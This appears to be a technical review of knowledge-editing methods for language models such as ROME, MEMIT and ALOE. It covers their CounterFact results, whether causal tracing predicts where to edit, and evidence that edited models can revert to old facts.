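The number $s(x)$ is the share of the edit that $x$ receives. It is 1 for $k$. In the example, it is 0.2 for $(1,0)$, 0.8 for $(0,1)$ and 0 for $(4,-1)$, which is perpendicular to $C^{-1}k$. The edit depends only on the input's component along $C^{-1}k$ and changes the output only along $v - Wk$, so it is a rank-one update. Like steering, it adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream, but here the input determines the multiple.

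Removing a direction $u$ from the activations is also a rank-one update. The operation $h - (h\cdot u)\,u$ multiplies $h$ by $I - uu^\top$, so it reads and writes along $u$. The closed-form LEACE edit, which erases gender by making the class means equal, is even closer to ROME. For two classes and data centred on zero, ROME's formula gives exactly the LEACE edit if $W$ is the identity, $k$ is the difference between the class means and the new value $v$ is zero. The edit then maps the difference between the means for men and women to zero.

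*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) starts with a set of ROME edits and, for each one, constructs a change along a single direction of the layer's activations that has approximately the same effect. Every row of the matrix that a ROME edit adds is a multiple of the same vector, which also makes the edit easier to detect. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this pattern to identify which layer someone has edited.

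### Results on CounterFact

Older tests were too lax to show whether an edit had spread too far. zsRE, a set of factual questions, measures specificity with a randomly chosen unrelated question, and the score barely differed between editing methods. Meng and colleagues therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The record includes two rewordings of the prompt and ten prompts about other organizations in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent. An edit counts as effective if "Glasgow" becomes more likely than "Ankara" for the university, and as specific if "Ankara" stays more likely for the other organizations.

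These are the results for 7,500 facts in GPT-2 XL:

| Method | Edited prompt | Rewordings | Nearby subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The unedited model, in the first row, already preferred the wrong city for about a fifth of the nearby subjects, and ROME lowered the score in the last column by only 2.7 points. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, ROME succeeded on 99.1% of rewordings, while the score for nearby subjects fell from 83.0% to 78.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the score for nearby subjects to 10.3%.

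After a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, the new object's probability exceeded the original object's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt, but by only 62.7 points on rewordings of it.

### Why its makers trusted the edit

On their project page, Meng and colleagues distinguish knowing a fact from saying it. A model that has only learned to repeat "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" should fail when the wording changes, and a model that says "Rome" too readily should also place other landmarks there. Most competing methods failed in at least one of these ways, and ROME largely avoided both.

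The edited models also wrote text that was consistent with the new facts in ways the edits had not specified. One placed the Eiffel Tower across from St. Peter's Basilica. After an edit that made the physicist Pierre Curie's field medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as the inventor of the first vaccine, but it still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy. Fifteen volunteers compared texts about 50 edited facts from ROME and from limited fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but 1.3 times less likely to rate it as more fluent. Some edits changed too much about the subject. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, one text described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

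The main evidence in "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" for where facts are stored is that editing worked best at the locations causal tracing had identified. The paper tested ROME at many combinations of token and layer. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and generalization peaked at layer 18. The tracing and editing results match on average, and later work tested whether they also match for individual facts.

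Meng and colleagues also edited attention weights in layer 33, where attention had its largest traced effect. The edited model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome when given the original prompt, but called it a symbol of France when asked what the tower was. They took this to mean that the late attention layers control what the model outputs rather than the facts it stores. However, they used limited fine-tuning for the attention weights and ROME's formula for the feed-forward layer. Limited fine-tuning also generalized poorly in a feed-forward layer, succeeding on only 48.7% of rewordings. The difference in method may therefore explain much of the difference in results that they attributed to location.

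Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying storage, not as a practical way to update a model, and they named several limits. ROME changes one fact at a time (MEMIT, their next method, handles many). Its edits also work in only one direction. Editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which needs a separate edit. Under the formula, the new value enters the stream only when a token's key overlaps with the key for "Space Needle", and in the reversed sentence the model has to answer before that name appears.

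### How narrowly the keys match

For the same reason, an edit can fail when the prompt contains the right subject in a different form. In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured the overlap between the key used for an edit and the keys for other versions of the same subject in Llama 2. Their normalized score is 1 for the original key, and for keys of equal length it is the share $s(x)$. Rewording the subject, such as changing "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia", generally lowered the score below 0.4. Adding a long unrelated text to the prompt lowered it to between 0.2 and 0.9.

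A share of 0.4 may be too small to change the answer. Suppose again that a feed-forward layer adds 3 to the score of "Italy" for the Colosseum and an attention head adds another 2. An edit replaces the layer's output with 3 for "Spain". If a rewording receives 40% of the edit, the layer adds 1.8 to "Italy" and 1.2 to "Spain". The head adds its 2 to "Italy", so the model still answers "Italy", by 3.8 to 1.2. The editor could enlarge the new value so that the layer adds 10 to "Spain" at the original key. The rewording would then give 4 for "Spain" and 3.8 for "Italy". But if the Pantheon started with the same scores and its key also had a share of 0.4, the model would place it in Spain too.

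Yan and colleagues also found unwanted overlaps when they searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for unrelated passages whose keys are close to those of CounterFact subjects. The closest match for Michael Jordan was a passage about career assists that ends in "Kobe". The search was designed to find the worst cases, so it shows that overlaps exist but not how often an ordinary prompt would cause one.

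They then made ROME edits to Llama 2 7B one at a time and counted an edit as successful only if the new object was the model's top prediction. ROME succeeded on all the original prompts, but on only 63.8% of reworded prompts and 61.0% of prompts with a reworded subject. The rate for reworded prompts is well below the 96.4% in the original paper, though part of the gap must come from the stricter measure and the different model. Adding long unrelated contexts lowered the success rate less, to 89.8%. Shuffling the subject's tokens lowered it to 13.0%, but failing to recognize "ia Sloven" as Slovenia is hardly a mistake.

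As a remedy, Yan and colleagues trained a small adapter that moves the keys of reworded subjects towards the key of the edit. On rewordings it had not seen in training, the adapter raised ROME's success rate from 62.6% to 75.5%. The share of related facts that stayed intact fell from 96.1% to 94.6%.

Even the position of a name in the prompt can change its key. According to *Rebuilding ROME* (2024), ROME's published code departs from the formula by using the averaged key in one place and a key from the single edit prompt in another. If the two keys differ greatly, the denominator of $\Lambda$ can come close to zero, which makes the update enormous, and a single edit can disable the model. Using the averaged key throughout avoids this. But *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) reports that for subjects whose edits had disabled the model, the corrected edit often failed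 on the prompt it was meant for. In GPT-2 XL, putting random text in front of that prompt made the edit work for all of these subjects, but it still succeeded on only 16.9% of rewordings.

An edit can be too narrow and too broad at once. In an informal test, a researcher edited GPT-2 so that cheese no longer came from cow's milk. The edit didn't change the answer for "fromage", the French word for cheese, but it made "milk" less likely for cheddar, feta and gouda. How much keys overlap depends on how the model represents words in that layer, which need not match what a person would count as the same subject.

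### Separating the trigger from the content

ROME searches carefully for the vector to write, but it takes whatever trigger the model's own keys provide. Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, published in September 2026, treat these as two problems. The "write" is the vector that carries the new fact, and the "address" determines which inputs receive it. Their method also changes a single feed-forward layer, but the layer now computes

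$$Wh + U\,g(h), \qquad g(h) = \phi\bigl(\alpha \odot (V^\top \bar h - \tau)\bigr).$$

Here $h$ is the key that arrives at the layer, and $\bar h$ is the same vector rescaled to length 1. Each edit has an address, which is a column of $V$, and a write, which is a column of $U$. The inner product of the address with $\bar h$ measures how well they match. The formula subtracts the edit's threshold $\tau$ from this inner product, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the edit responds to the difference. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The function $\phi$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 that Li and colleagues cut off near the bottom, so that a poor match gives exactly zero.

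In ROME, the edit's strength is proportional to the match. Suppose an ALOE gate used the shares from the small example as match scores, with a threshold of 0.5 and a sharpness of 30. The key with a share of 0.2 would get almost none of the edit and the key with 0.8 almost all of it, but a rewording with a share of 0.4 would get only about 5%. A threshold protects unrelated facts, but by itself it makes the edit even narrower, so the gate needs good addresses.

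Li and colleagues therefore train them. For each edit, they use rewordings that should trigger it, unrelated prompts that should not, and prompts about the same subject with a different relation. ROME can't distinguish this last group from the edited prompt. In a question about the Eiffel Tower, for example, it takes its key at the end of the tower's name, before the model has processed whether the question is about the tower's city or its architect. ROME then relies on later attention to select the relevant part of the edit. ALOE takes its key from the full request, including both subject and relation. When the researchers left out the subject, 632 edits shared only 179 different addresses.

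The training then adjusts the addresses to the keys that occur while the model generates text, and sets each threshold above the closest unwanted input. Finally, it fits all the writes together, because one input may open several gates. Leaving out the address adjustment lowered efficacy by 55.0 percentage points, and leaving out the thresholds lowered specificity by 96.5 points.

Li and colleagues tested ALOE on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of between 839 and 1,301 facts, including CounterFact. The edited models gave the new answer for 95.5% to 99.9% of the edited prompts, and 98.1% to 100% of unrelated behavior stayed the same. ROME, which was designed to edit one fact at a time, either lost most of its edits or, in Qwen3 8B, kept them but changed most unrelated behavior (a specificity of 20% or less). But with ALOE, the models gave the new answer for only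 21.7% to 47.2% of reworded prompts, less than with the best competing method on each model.

In 256 CounterFact cases on Llama 3.1 8B, the right gate opened to 0.860 on average for the original request but to only 0.057 for a rewording, so most rewordings never received the new fact. A better write would not have helped them. This is surprising because, in a separate test, the learned addresses matched 99.1% of the prompts they should have, compared with 18.0% for the model's raw activations. The later steps may be responsible, because they fit the addresses to text generated from the original requests.

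In other cases the gate opened but the model still answered wrongly. Li and colleagues attribute these errors to the write. Some may have occurred because other components kept adding to the old answer, as in the Colosseum example, but the researchers did not measure those contributions.

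## Testing whether the place where a fact is found is the place to edit

On average across facts, Meng and colleagues' tracing and editing results both pointed to the middle layers. If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, it should also predict which layer to edit for that particular fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this one fact at a time in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and found that tracing did not predict which layer to edit.

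### A tracing effect and an edit score for every fact

The test used GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and 652 facts from CounterFact that the model already completed correctly. ROME and its successor MEMIT edit this model within layers 4 to 9. But for many of the facts, the tracing effect peaked in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

For each fact and layer, Hase and colleagues computed two numbers. The tracing effect is the indirect effect from causal tracing, divided by the probability that the right answer lost to the noise, so a full recovery counts as 1. They restored the feed-forward outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and used the token with the largest effect. The edit score is the share of the possible improvement that an edit to that layer achieves:

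$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{new}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}.$$

An edit that raises the new object's probability from 0.02 to 0.90 scores $0.88/0.98 = 0.90$.

They then edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers, starting from the unedited model each time. If edits worked best where the model stores the fact, the two numbers would rise together. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, their correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Regressions over all the layers gave the same picture:

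| Predictor of the edit score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks because the regression mostly separates the last layer, where ROME can hardly ever work, from eight others where it almost always does. ROME's average score was above 96% at each of those eight layers, and the prediction errors that Hase and colleagues report imply that it was close to zero at the last. ROME fails there because it writes its new value at the last token of the subject, and after the last layer no attention remains to carry that value to the end of the prompt. Scores at the other eight layers were so close to the maximum that they left little variation for tracing to predict.

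But tracing did no better at predicting success on rewordings, a measure with more room for variation. The choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance, the tracing effect 0.1% and both together 30.3%. Because most facts might be so spread out that any edit hits part of them, Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the explained variance only from 92.7% to 92.9%. The conclusion also held for GPT-2 XL, for the zsRE questions, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them.

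The best layer to edit also depends on what the editor wants to preserve. In one test, the unedited model generated short texts about each subject, and the researchers measured how much the edit lowered the probability the model assigned to them. Later layers generally did better on this test, while earlier layers mostly did better on the other scores.

### Five editing tasks

A new fact might not need to go where the old one was, so inserting one could be the wrong test. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four more tasks, each of which has something in common with causal tracing. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the five tasks are:

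| Task | Subject in the prompt | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Clean | Make "Sweden" more likely |
| Tracing reversal | Clean | Make the answer from the corrupted run more likely |
| Fact erasure | Clean | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Clean | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Corrupted by noise | Make "Spain" more likely |

They ran each task with ROME, with MEMIT on five layers, and with fine-tuning limited to one layer or to five. Across these 20 combinations, adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the explained variance by at most 3.2 percentage points. This largest gain, from 63.4% to 66.6%, came with fact forcing and fine-tuning of five layers. On the other tasks, the gain was never more than about 1.5 points.

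Fact forcing is the closest match to causal tracing, since both start from a corrupted subject and the goal is to recover the right answer. Hase and colleagues attribute the gain to the corrupted input, because changing only the target, or lowering a probability instead of raising it, made little difference. When noise has removed the information about the subject, an edit has to supply what a restored activation would have.

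Even here, the tracing effect alone explained only about 10% of the variance in editing success, and about two thirds of that could also be explained by the choice of layer. Tracing restores an activation that the model itself computed for the prompt, whereas fine-tuning can make any change to the weights that produces the right answer. Hase and colleagues say only that there must be deeper reasons for the mismatch between tracing and editing results.

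### Where a fact is and where an edit works

These results show that tracing doesn't help in choosing which layer to edit, but a fact could still have a location. Suppose that layer 10 adds 3 to the score of "Italy" for the Colosseum and no other layer contributes anything. The fact is then located at layer 10, and tracing will find it there. But an editor who makes layer 15 add 10 to "Spain" will change the answer to "Spain", by 10 to 3. The editor could also erase the fact by making layer 15 subtract 10 from "Italy".

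Hase and colleagues propose a similar explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit to one layer could then override information built up over five or ten others. They find this surprising because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, so it should matter where information enters the residual stream. Edits at different layers may still work because ROME optimizes its new value separately for each layer, with all the later layers in place, so the value suits the layers that will process it.

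*KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that fits this idea. The researchers edited GPT-2 XL to output Germany as Elon Musk's birthplace, and checked which word ranked first based on the activation after each layer. Before the edit, "South", for South Africa, reached first place at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" was already first at layer 24. Causal tracing had pointed to layer 7 for this fact, and an edit there gave similar results. If the edit had only replaced the stored birthplace, "Germany" should have reached first place at about the same layer as "South".

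An edit can even work through a route that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows how with two directions inside a feed-forward layer. Suppose the first coordinate of the layer's internal activation is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but no later component reads it. The second coordinate could change the answer, but it is 0 for both buildings. The layer therefore contributes nothing to telling them apart. Now copy the component along the diagonal $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ from the Eiffel Tower's run into the Colosseum's. The activation changes from $(-1,0)$ to

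$$(-1,0) + \sqrt2\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(1,1) = (0,1).$$

The second coordinate is now active, so the answer can change. The paper argues that rank-one edits can also work through such dormant routes, which would explain why ROME succeeds in layers that don't store the fact.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked the reverse question, whether a successful edit shows that the editor has found the right place. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model with 1,024 attention heads. An existing method uses probes to pick the 16 heads whose outputs best separate true from false answers, then adds a fixed vector to each. With this method, editing the chosen heads worked much better than editing 16 random ones. But when Wang and Veitch trained the edit for each set to work as well as possible, the random heads often did as well as the chosen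 ones, and both came close to the result of an edit trained on all the heads. They then trained edits to 24 randomly picked heads, one head at a time. Five of these edits matched the result for all the heads, though none of the five heads had high probe accuracy.

The experiment tested only one behavior on one benchmark, and the chosen heads did keep a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. Still, it shows how a weak editing method can make a location look special. Wang and Veitch point out that "localized" can mean anything from "an edit here changes the behavior" to "the behavior depends on this place and no other". A successful edit supports only the first claim, but monitoring a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads would require the second.

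### Choosing layers by what they do

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit. In their experiments, editing the components it selected was often no better than fine-tuning the whole model. But they blame the practice of ranking components by their effect on the output, which they argue favors those that turn a retrieved fact into an answer. Editing those components leaves the fact in the activations, so a differently worded question may still elicit it. They therefore looked for the feed-forward layers that retrieve the fact.

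Researchers trained probes to predict, from the activations at each layer, whether each of 1,567 athletes plays basketball, baseball or football. They chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. The CounterFact dataset has too many different answers for this method, so there they worked backwards from the answer, corrupting single connections between components. They first found the components that affect the answer directly, then the feed-forward layers that affect it most through those components. They then fine-tuned only the chosen layers to give the new answers, adding loss terms to preserve other facts and performance on ordinary text. The main alternatives had the same number of trainable weights.

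In one task, the researchers edited models to associate 16 or 64 athletes with the wrong sport, then tested them with multiple-choice questions, a format they had not used in the editing. Models edited in the retrieval layers chose the new sport at a rate more than 40 percentage points higher than models edited elsewhere. The researchers then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the old answers came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the retrieval layers. These results are averages over Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3 8B.

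Probes also recovered the old sport almost perfectly from the early layers of models edited at the layers causal tracing had picked. This is weaker evidence, because an edit cannot change activations in earlier layers. The retraining result comes from a single task. On CounterFact, retraining hardly restored the old facts after any of the edits, and when the researchers reassigned every player of one sport to golf, most methods of choosing layers worked about equally well.

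Guo and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, although Guo and colleagues present their work as a reply. An edit to almost any layer can produce the new answer, but edits to some layers do so more reliably when the question changes format or the model gets further training. Guo and colleagues also chose layers for a whole group of facts. They did not test whether a fact that the model retrieves unusually early needs an unusually early edit, the kind of prediction that failed in GPT-J.

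### One fact, several wordings

A fact may also lack a single location because the model retrieves it differently for different questions. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this with "knowledge neurons", the neurons in feed-forward layers that contribute most to an answer. They identified these neurons separately for several wordings of each fact. Their score was the number of neurons found for at least two wordings, divided by the number found for any. If three wordings gave neurons {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {5, 6, 7}, the score would be 2/7, about 0.29.

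In LLaMA 3 8B, 77% of facts counted as inconsistent under all three methods of finding the neurons, compared with 42% in GPT-2. These percentages depend on the cutoff, but even the facts that counted as consistent in LLaMA 3 had average scores of only 0.16 to 0.19.

Chen and colleagues then tried to erase facts from LLaMA 3 by setting the weights of the neurons for one wording to zero. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for how well the erasure carried over to other wordings was 0.30 for consistent facts and 0.04 for inconsistent ones. Zeroing the weights of the neurons for every wording raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40. But it also lowered the score for preserving unrelated answers from 0.90 to 0.50 and more than doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text.

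The researchers got better results with a compromise, choosing neurons that scored highly on average and varied little between wordings. Erasure then carried over to other wordings with a score of 0.30, while perplexity rose by only 9%. Different wordings of even an inconsistent fact seem to share some neurons, which a search with a single wording can miss. None of these edits was very reliable, though, since erasure of inconsistent facts scored between 0.34 and 0.36 even on the original wording.

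Attention helps determine which neurons respond. When Chen and colleagues weakened the strongest attention scores, the neurons for the current wording fired less, while other neurons hardly changed. An editor who looks only at feed-forward weights therefore misses part of why one wording triggers an edit and another does not.

Rewording a fact can change the layer that causal tracing identifies, so the differences are not limited to neurons within one layer. Benz and colleagues traced three wordings of the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL to layers 16, 12 and 20, and two wordings about the Space Needle to layers 18 and 14. They present these as examples, not as a statistical test. All of these layers are in the region that Meng and colleagues found on average, so a trace may identify a region but not a single layer within it.

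### The same region in diffusion models

This region also appears in masked diffusion language models, which start with a row of masks where the answer should go and fill them in over several steps, using attention to both earlier and later tokens. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, with ordinary models of about the same size. In all of them, the effects measured by causal tracing peaked in the early-to-middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject. LLaDA is the better evidence because its developers trained it from scratch, while Dream started from the weights of an ordinary model, Qwen2.5. The peaks were weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even for facts that both kinds of model predicted with similar confidence.

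Edits to the diffusion models also worked best at the last subject token and in the early-to-middle layers. But the best layers for editing only partly overlapped with the layers identified by tracing, so Park and Jo chose where to edit by trying different layers and measuring the results.

Even in well-chosen layers, edits often failed when the new answer had more than one token. To change Lionel Messi's team to "Inter Miami", the researchers optimized the edit with both words masked. But when generating the answer, the model fills in one word first and then has to complete the other, and the edit was never optimized for a half-finished answer. Including half-finished answers in the optimization restored much of the lost performance without moving the edit to other layers.

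## What remains of the old fact after an edit

Hase and colleagues suggested that an edit may override a stored fact instead of replacing it. If so, the old fact should still be in the model, and some prompts might bring it back.

### An edited model that reverts

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, describe a Llama 3 8B model edited to name a new president of the United States. The model completed "The President of the United States is" with the new name. But when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" came before the same prompt, the model went back to "Joe Biden". They call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the plain prompt but returns to the old one when text of this kind comes first.

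They used three kinds of opening text: a Wikipedia summary of up to three sentences about the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question that states the old fact. The test sets contain 1,011 cases based on CounterFact and 469 based on zsRE, all about facts the models got right before the edit. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B reverted to the old answer on the CounterFact cases. PMET and AlphaEdit are later methods that also rewrite feed-forward weights.

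| Method | Wikipedia summary | Repeated answer | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| MEMIT | 53% | 40% | 37% |
| PMET | 70% | 67% | 39% |
| AlphaEdit | 73% | 68% | 35% |
| MEND | 35% | 34% | 34% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 31% | 29% |

Without the opening text, all six methods made the new answer more likely than the old one in at least 95% of cases.

Ordinary edits would revert less often than these rates suggest, because Xie and colleagues built the test sets only from cases that had reverted after an edit with at least one of ROME, MEMIT and MEND. They did not use PMET or AlphaEdit to select cases, but edits with those methods also reverted at high rates, so the same cases are hard for other methods too. The rates also vary between models. After MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5 7B reverted in 31% to 37% of the CounterFact cases, and the 14B version in 66% to 79%.

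### Where the old answer comes from

To find out what the opening text changes, Xie and colleagues ran each edited model with and without it, then copied single activations from the run with the text into the run without it. In the earlier layers, copying the activation at the last token of the subject made the new answer less likely. In the later layers, copying the activation at the end of the prompt made the old answer more likely than the new one.

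They used the "logit lens", which multiplies an activation from the middle of the model by the final matrix, as though it came from the last layer. This shows roughly which words the activation already makes likely. At the last subject token, the opening text made the new answer harder to detect, for example in layers 5 to 15 of Llama 3, but the old answer still ranked below the new one there. So the text seems to weaken the new fact at the subject, while the old answer enters later.

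The old answer seems to enter through attention. At the end of the prompt, feed-forward layers lowered its probability under the logit lens, while some late attention layers raised it sharply. Xie and colleagues zeroed the output of every attention head that gave the old answer a probability above 10%. In Llama 3 after ROME edits, this reduced the old answer's final probability from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised the new answer's from 16.5% to 20.7%. The old answer remained more probable than the new one on average in all six combinations of three models and two editing methods, so these heads are only part of the cause.

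The output matrix $W$ of each head is a sum of rank-one pieces, so for an input $x$

$$Wx = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot x)\,u_i.$$

Each piece writes a vector $u_i$, called a left singular vector, with its strength set by the number $\sigma_i$. For each head, Xie and colleagues selected the 5% of pieces that most raised the old answer's probability. In one head in layer 27 of Llama 3, the combined output of these pieces had the old answer among its top five words in 64% of cases, and the new answer in 5%. Part of this gap is expected, because they selected the pieces for favoring the old answer. In a better test, they removed the selected pieces from the heads while the model ran. This lowered the old answer's probability from 61.4% to 52.8% and raised the new one's from 16.1% to 20.5%.

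ROME and MEMIT don't change these heads, so the heads could still support the old fact, like the attention head that kept adding 2 to "Italy" in the Colosseum example. But all three kinds of opening text contain or describe the old answer. A head that copies names from the prompt could produce "Joe Biden" even if the edit had removed every stored trace of him as president. Repeating the name of someone who was never president in the opening text would help tell the two explanations apart. If the edited model named that person as often as it named Biden, its return to "Joe Biden" would be weak evidence that the old fact survives.

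### Layers that compensate for a missing one

The Hydra effect is another reason to expect old facts to survive an edit. It is a kind of self-repair in which a later attention layer compensates for a missing one. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues studied it in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 CounterFact prompts. They replaced one layer's output with the same layer's output on unrelated prompts, then measured how much every other layer contributed to the score of the original answer.

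Late feed-forward layers also compensated. They often lower the score of the model's top answer, but they lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted this answer was missing. The two effects were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost score. If an attention layer had added 3 to the score of "Italy", removing it would lower that score by only 0.9.

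Researchers had suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a model. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, because their model self-repaired even though it was trained without dropout. They could only guess at the real cause.

Changing one feed-forward layer can replace a fact, which is surprising if later layers make up for missing information. But an edit also adds a strong signal for another answer, and later layers may not compensate for that as they would for missing information.

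### One mask for thousands of edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tried to undo ROME and MEMIT edits by setting some of the weights in an edited layer to zero. They multiplied the edited matrix $W'$ entry by entry with a mask $K$, a table of zeros and ones of the same shape, which keeps only the weights where $K$ is 1. In GPT-2 XL, $W'$ has about 10 million weights.

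For ROME, they made 3,000 separate edits, each starting from the unedited model, and trained one mask to work on all the resulting matrices. If $o$ is the old answer, $o^*$ the new one and $s$ the share of weights deleted, training minimizes

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL} + \max(0,\ s - 0.1) + \max\bigl(0,\ 3 - [\log P(o) - \log P(o^*)]\bigr).$$

The KL term, weighted by $\beta$, keeps the masked model's output close to that of the unedited model. The middle term penalizes deleting more than 10% of the weights. The last term is zero once the old answer is about 20 times as likely as the new one. The mask values lie between 0 and 1 during training, and the researchers round them at the end.

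They then applied the mask to edits they had not used to train it. An edit counts as reversed if the old answer becomes more likely than the new one.

| Edit | Weights deleted | Training edits reversed | Unseen edits reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% |
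| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% |

MEMIT changes several layers, but the mask covers only one of them.

A stricter measure gives similar results. In GPT-2 XL, the masked model's top prediction matched the unedited model's for 77% of the ROME edits in the test set. The mask can't have memorized these answers, because the test facts covered almost 1,700 subjects and weren't used to train it. Much of the information behind the old answers must therefore have survived the edit. The mask also reversed 77% of edits involving ten relations missing from its training data, though the figure was only 59% in LLaMA-3.2.

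The mask also repaired some of the damage ROME had done to GPT-2 XL. The edits had raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and the mask lowered it to 25.7. In LLaMA-3.2, where ROME had done little damage, the mask raised perplexity from 9.6 to 10.1.

Holmov and colleagues also kept the mask in place while making new edits with ROME. The success rate fell from 98% to 38%, and they concluded that edits need the masked weights. That conclusion is too strong, since more than a third of the edits still worked. Part of the drop may also come from ROME's formula, which spreads the update over the whole matrix as if every weight were available. When the mask removes some of those weights, the layer no longer produces exactly the target value. Testing a random mask of the same size would show how much of the drop this explains.

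### The case for over-attention

Holmov and colleagues argue that edits work through over-attention, in which later layers attend unusually strongly to the signal the edit writes. They say this signal overpowers the old fact without erasing it, and they also use this to explain why related facts often don't change with the edited one.

Holmov and colleagues measured each layer's contribution to an answer's score by applying the logit lens to the layer's output. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed 4.55 to the new answer after a ROME edit, 35 times the 0.13 it had contributed to the old answer in the unedited model. Attention's contributions rose sharply in the layers that followed, while those of the later feed-forward layers stayed about the same. The researchers take this as a sign that the later feed-forward layers still process the old fact. With the mask in place, the large signal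 at the edited layer and most of the extra contribution from attention disappeared.

The pattern is weaker in LLaMA-3.2. The edited layer's contribution grew only modestly, and attention's contribution did not rise sharply until layers 19 to 21. The new answers also remained very unlikely, with an average probability of about 0.0002 after a ROME edit, compared with 0.00002 for the old answers in the unedited model. In GPT-2 XL, the corresponding figures were 0.87 and 0.045. Unless there was a problem with the measurement, LLaMA's probabilities are too low for either answer to have usually been the model's top prediction. "Reversing" an edit in LLaMA may therefore often mean changing which of two words ranks higher when the model would hardly ever produce either.

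Even in GPT-2 XL, an attention head can contribute more without attending more. Its contribution depends on both its attention weight on a token and the signal stored there. If a head puts a weight of 0.5 on "Colosseum" and an edit raises the signal stored there from 1 to 10, the head's contribution rises from 0.5 to 5 while its attention weight stays at 0.5. Showing over-attention therefore requires measuring the attention weights themselves.

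The evidence about feed-forward layers is also ambiguous. The later layers contributed similar amounts to the new and the old answers, so we can't tell from their contributions which fact they were processing. McGrath and colleagues had already warned against drawing strong conclusions from a single layer's output, because a later feed-forward layer may partly undo it.

### Why recovery alone does not point to attention

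A ROME edit changes only one matrix, so subtracting the update restores the unedited model exactly, including the old fact. Removing enough of the update would therefore bring back the old answer whether the edit worked through attention or in some other way.

In a comparison with simpler methods, Holmov and colleagues deleted the 30% of weights that ROME had changed most, which reversed over 90% of edits. Identifying those weights requires the original matrix, and anyone who has it can just restore it. The trained mask doesn't need the original matrix after training, so it would be more useful to someone who has received an edited model.

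The trained mask mostly deletes weights that the edit hardly changed. In GPT-2 XL, the norm of the update was 1.85 at the masked positions and 18.47 over the whole matrix. If this is the Euclidean norm, the masked tenth of the weights contained only about 1% of the squared update. Suppose an edit raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.52. Undoing the edit would subtract 0.02, but the mask sets the weight to zero, which subtracts 0.52. The mask therefore does much more to the layer than remove the update, and may work partly as a second edit that counteracts the first.

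A single mask might also work on many edits because the updates resemble each other. ROME's update depends on the subject's key, the pattern of firing strengths in the edited layer. If the keys of different subjects share a large component, so do their updates, and a mask that counteracts that component would weaken all the updates.

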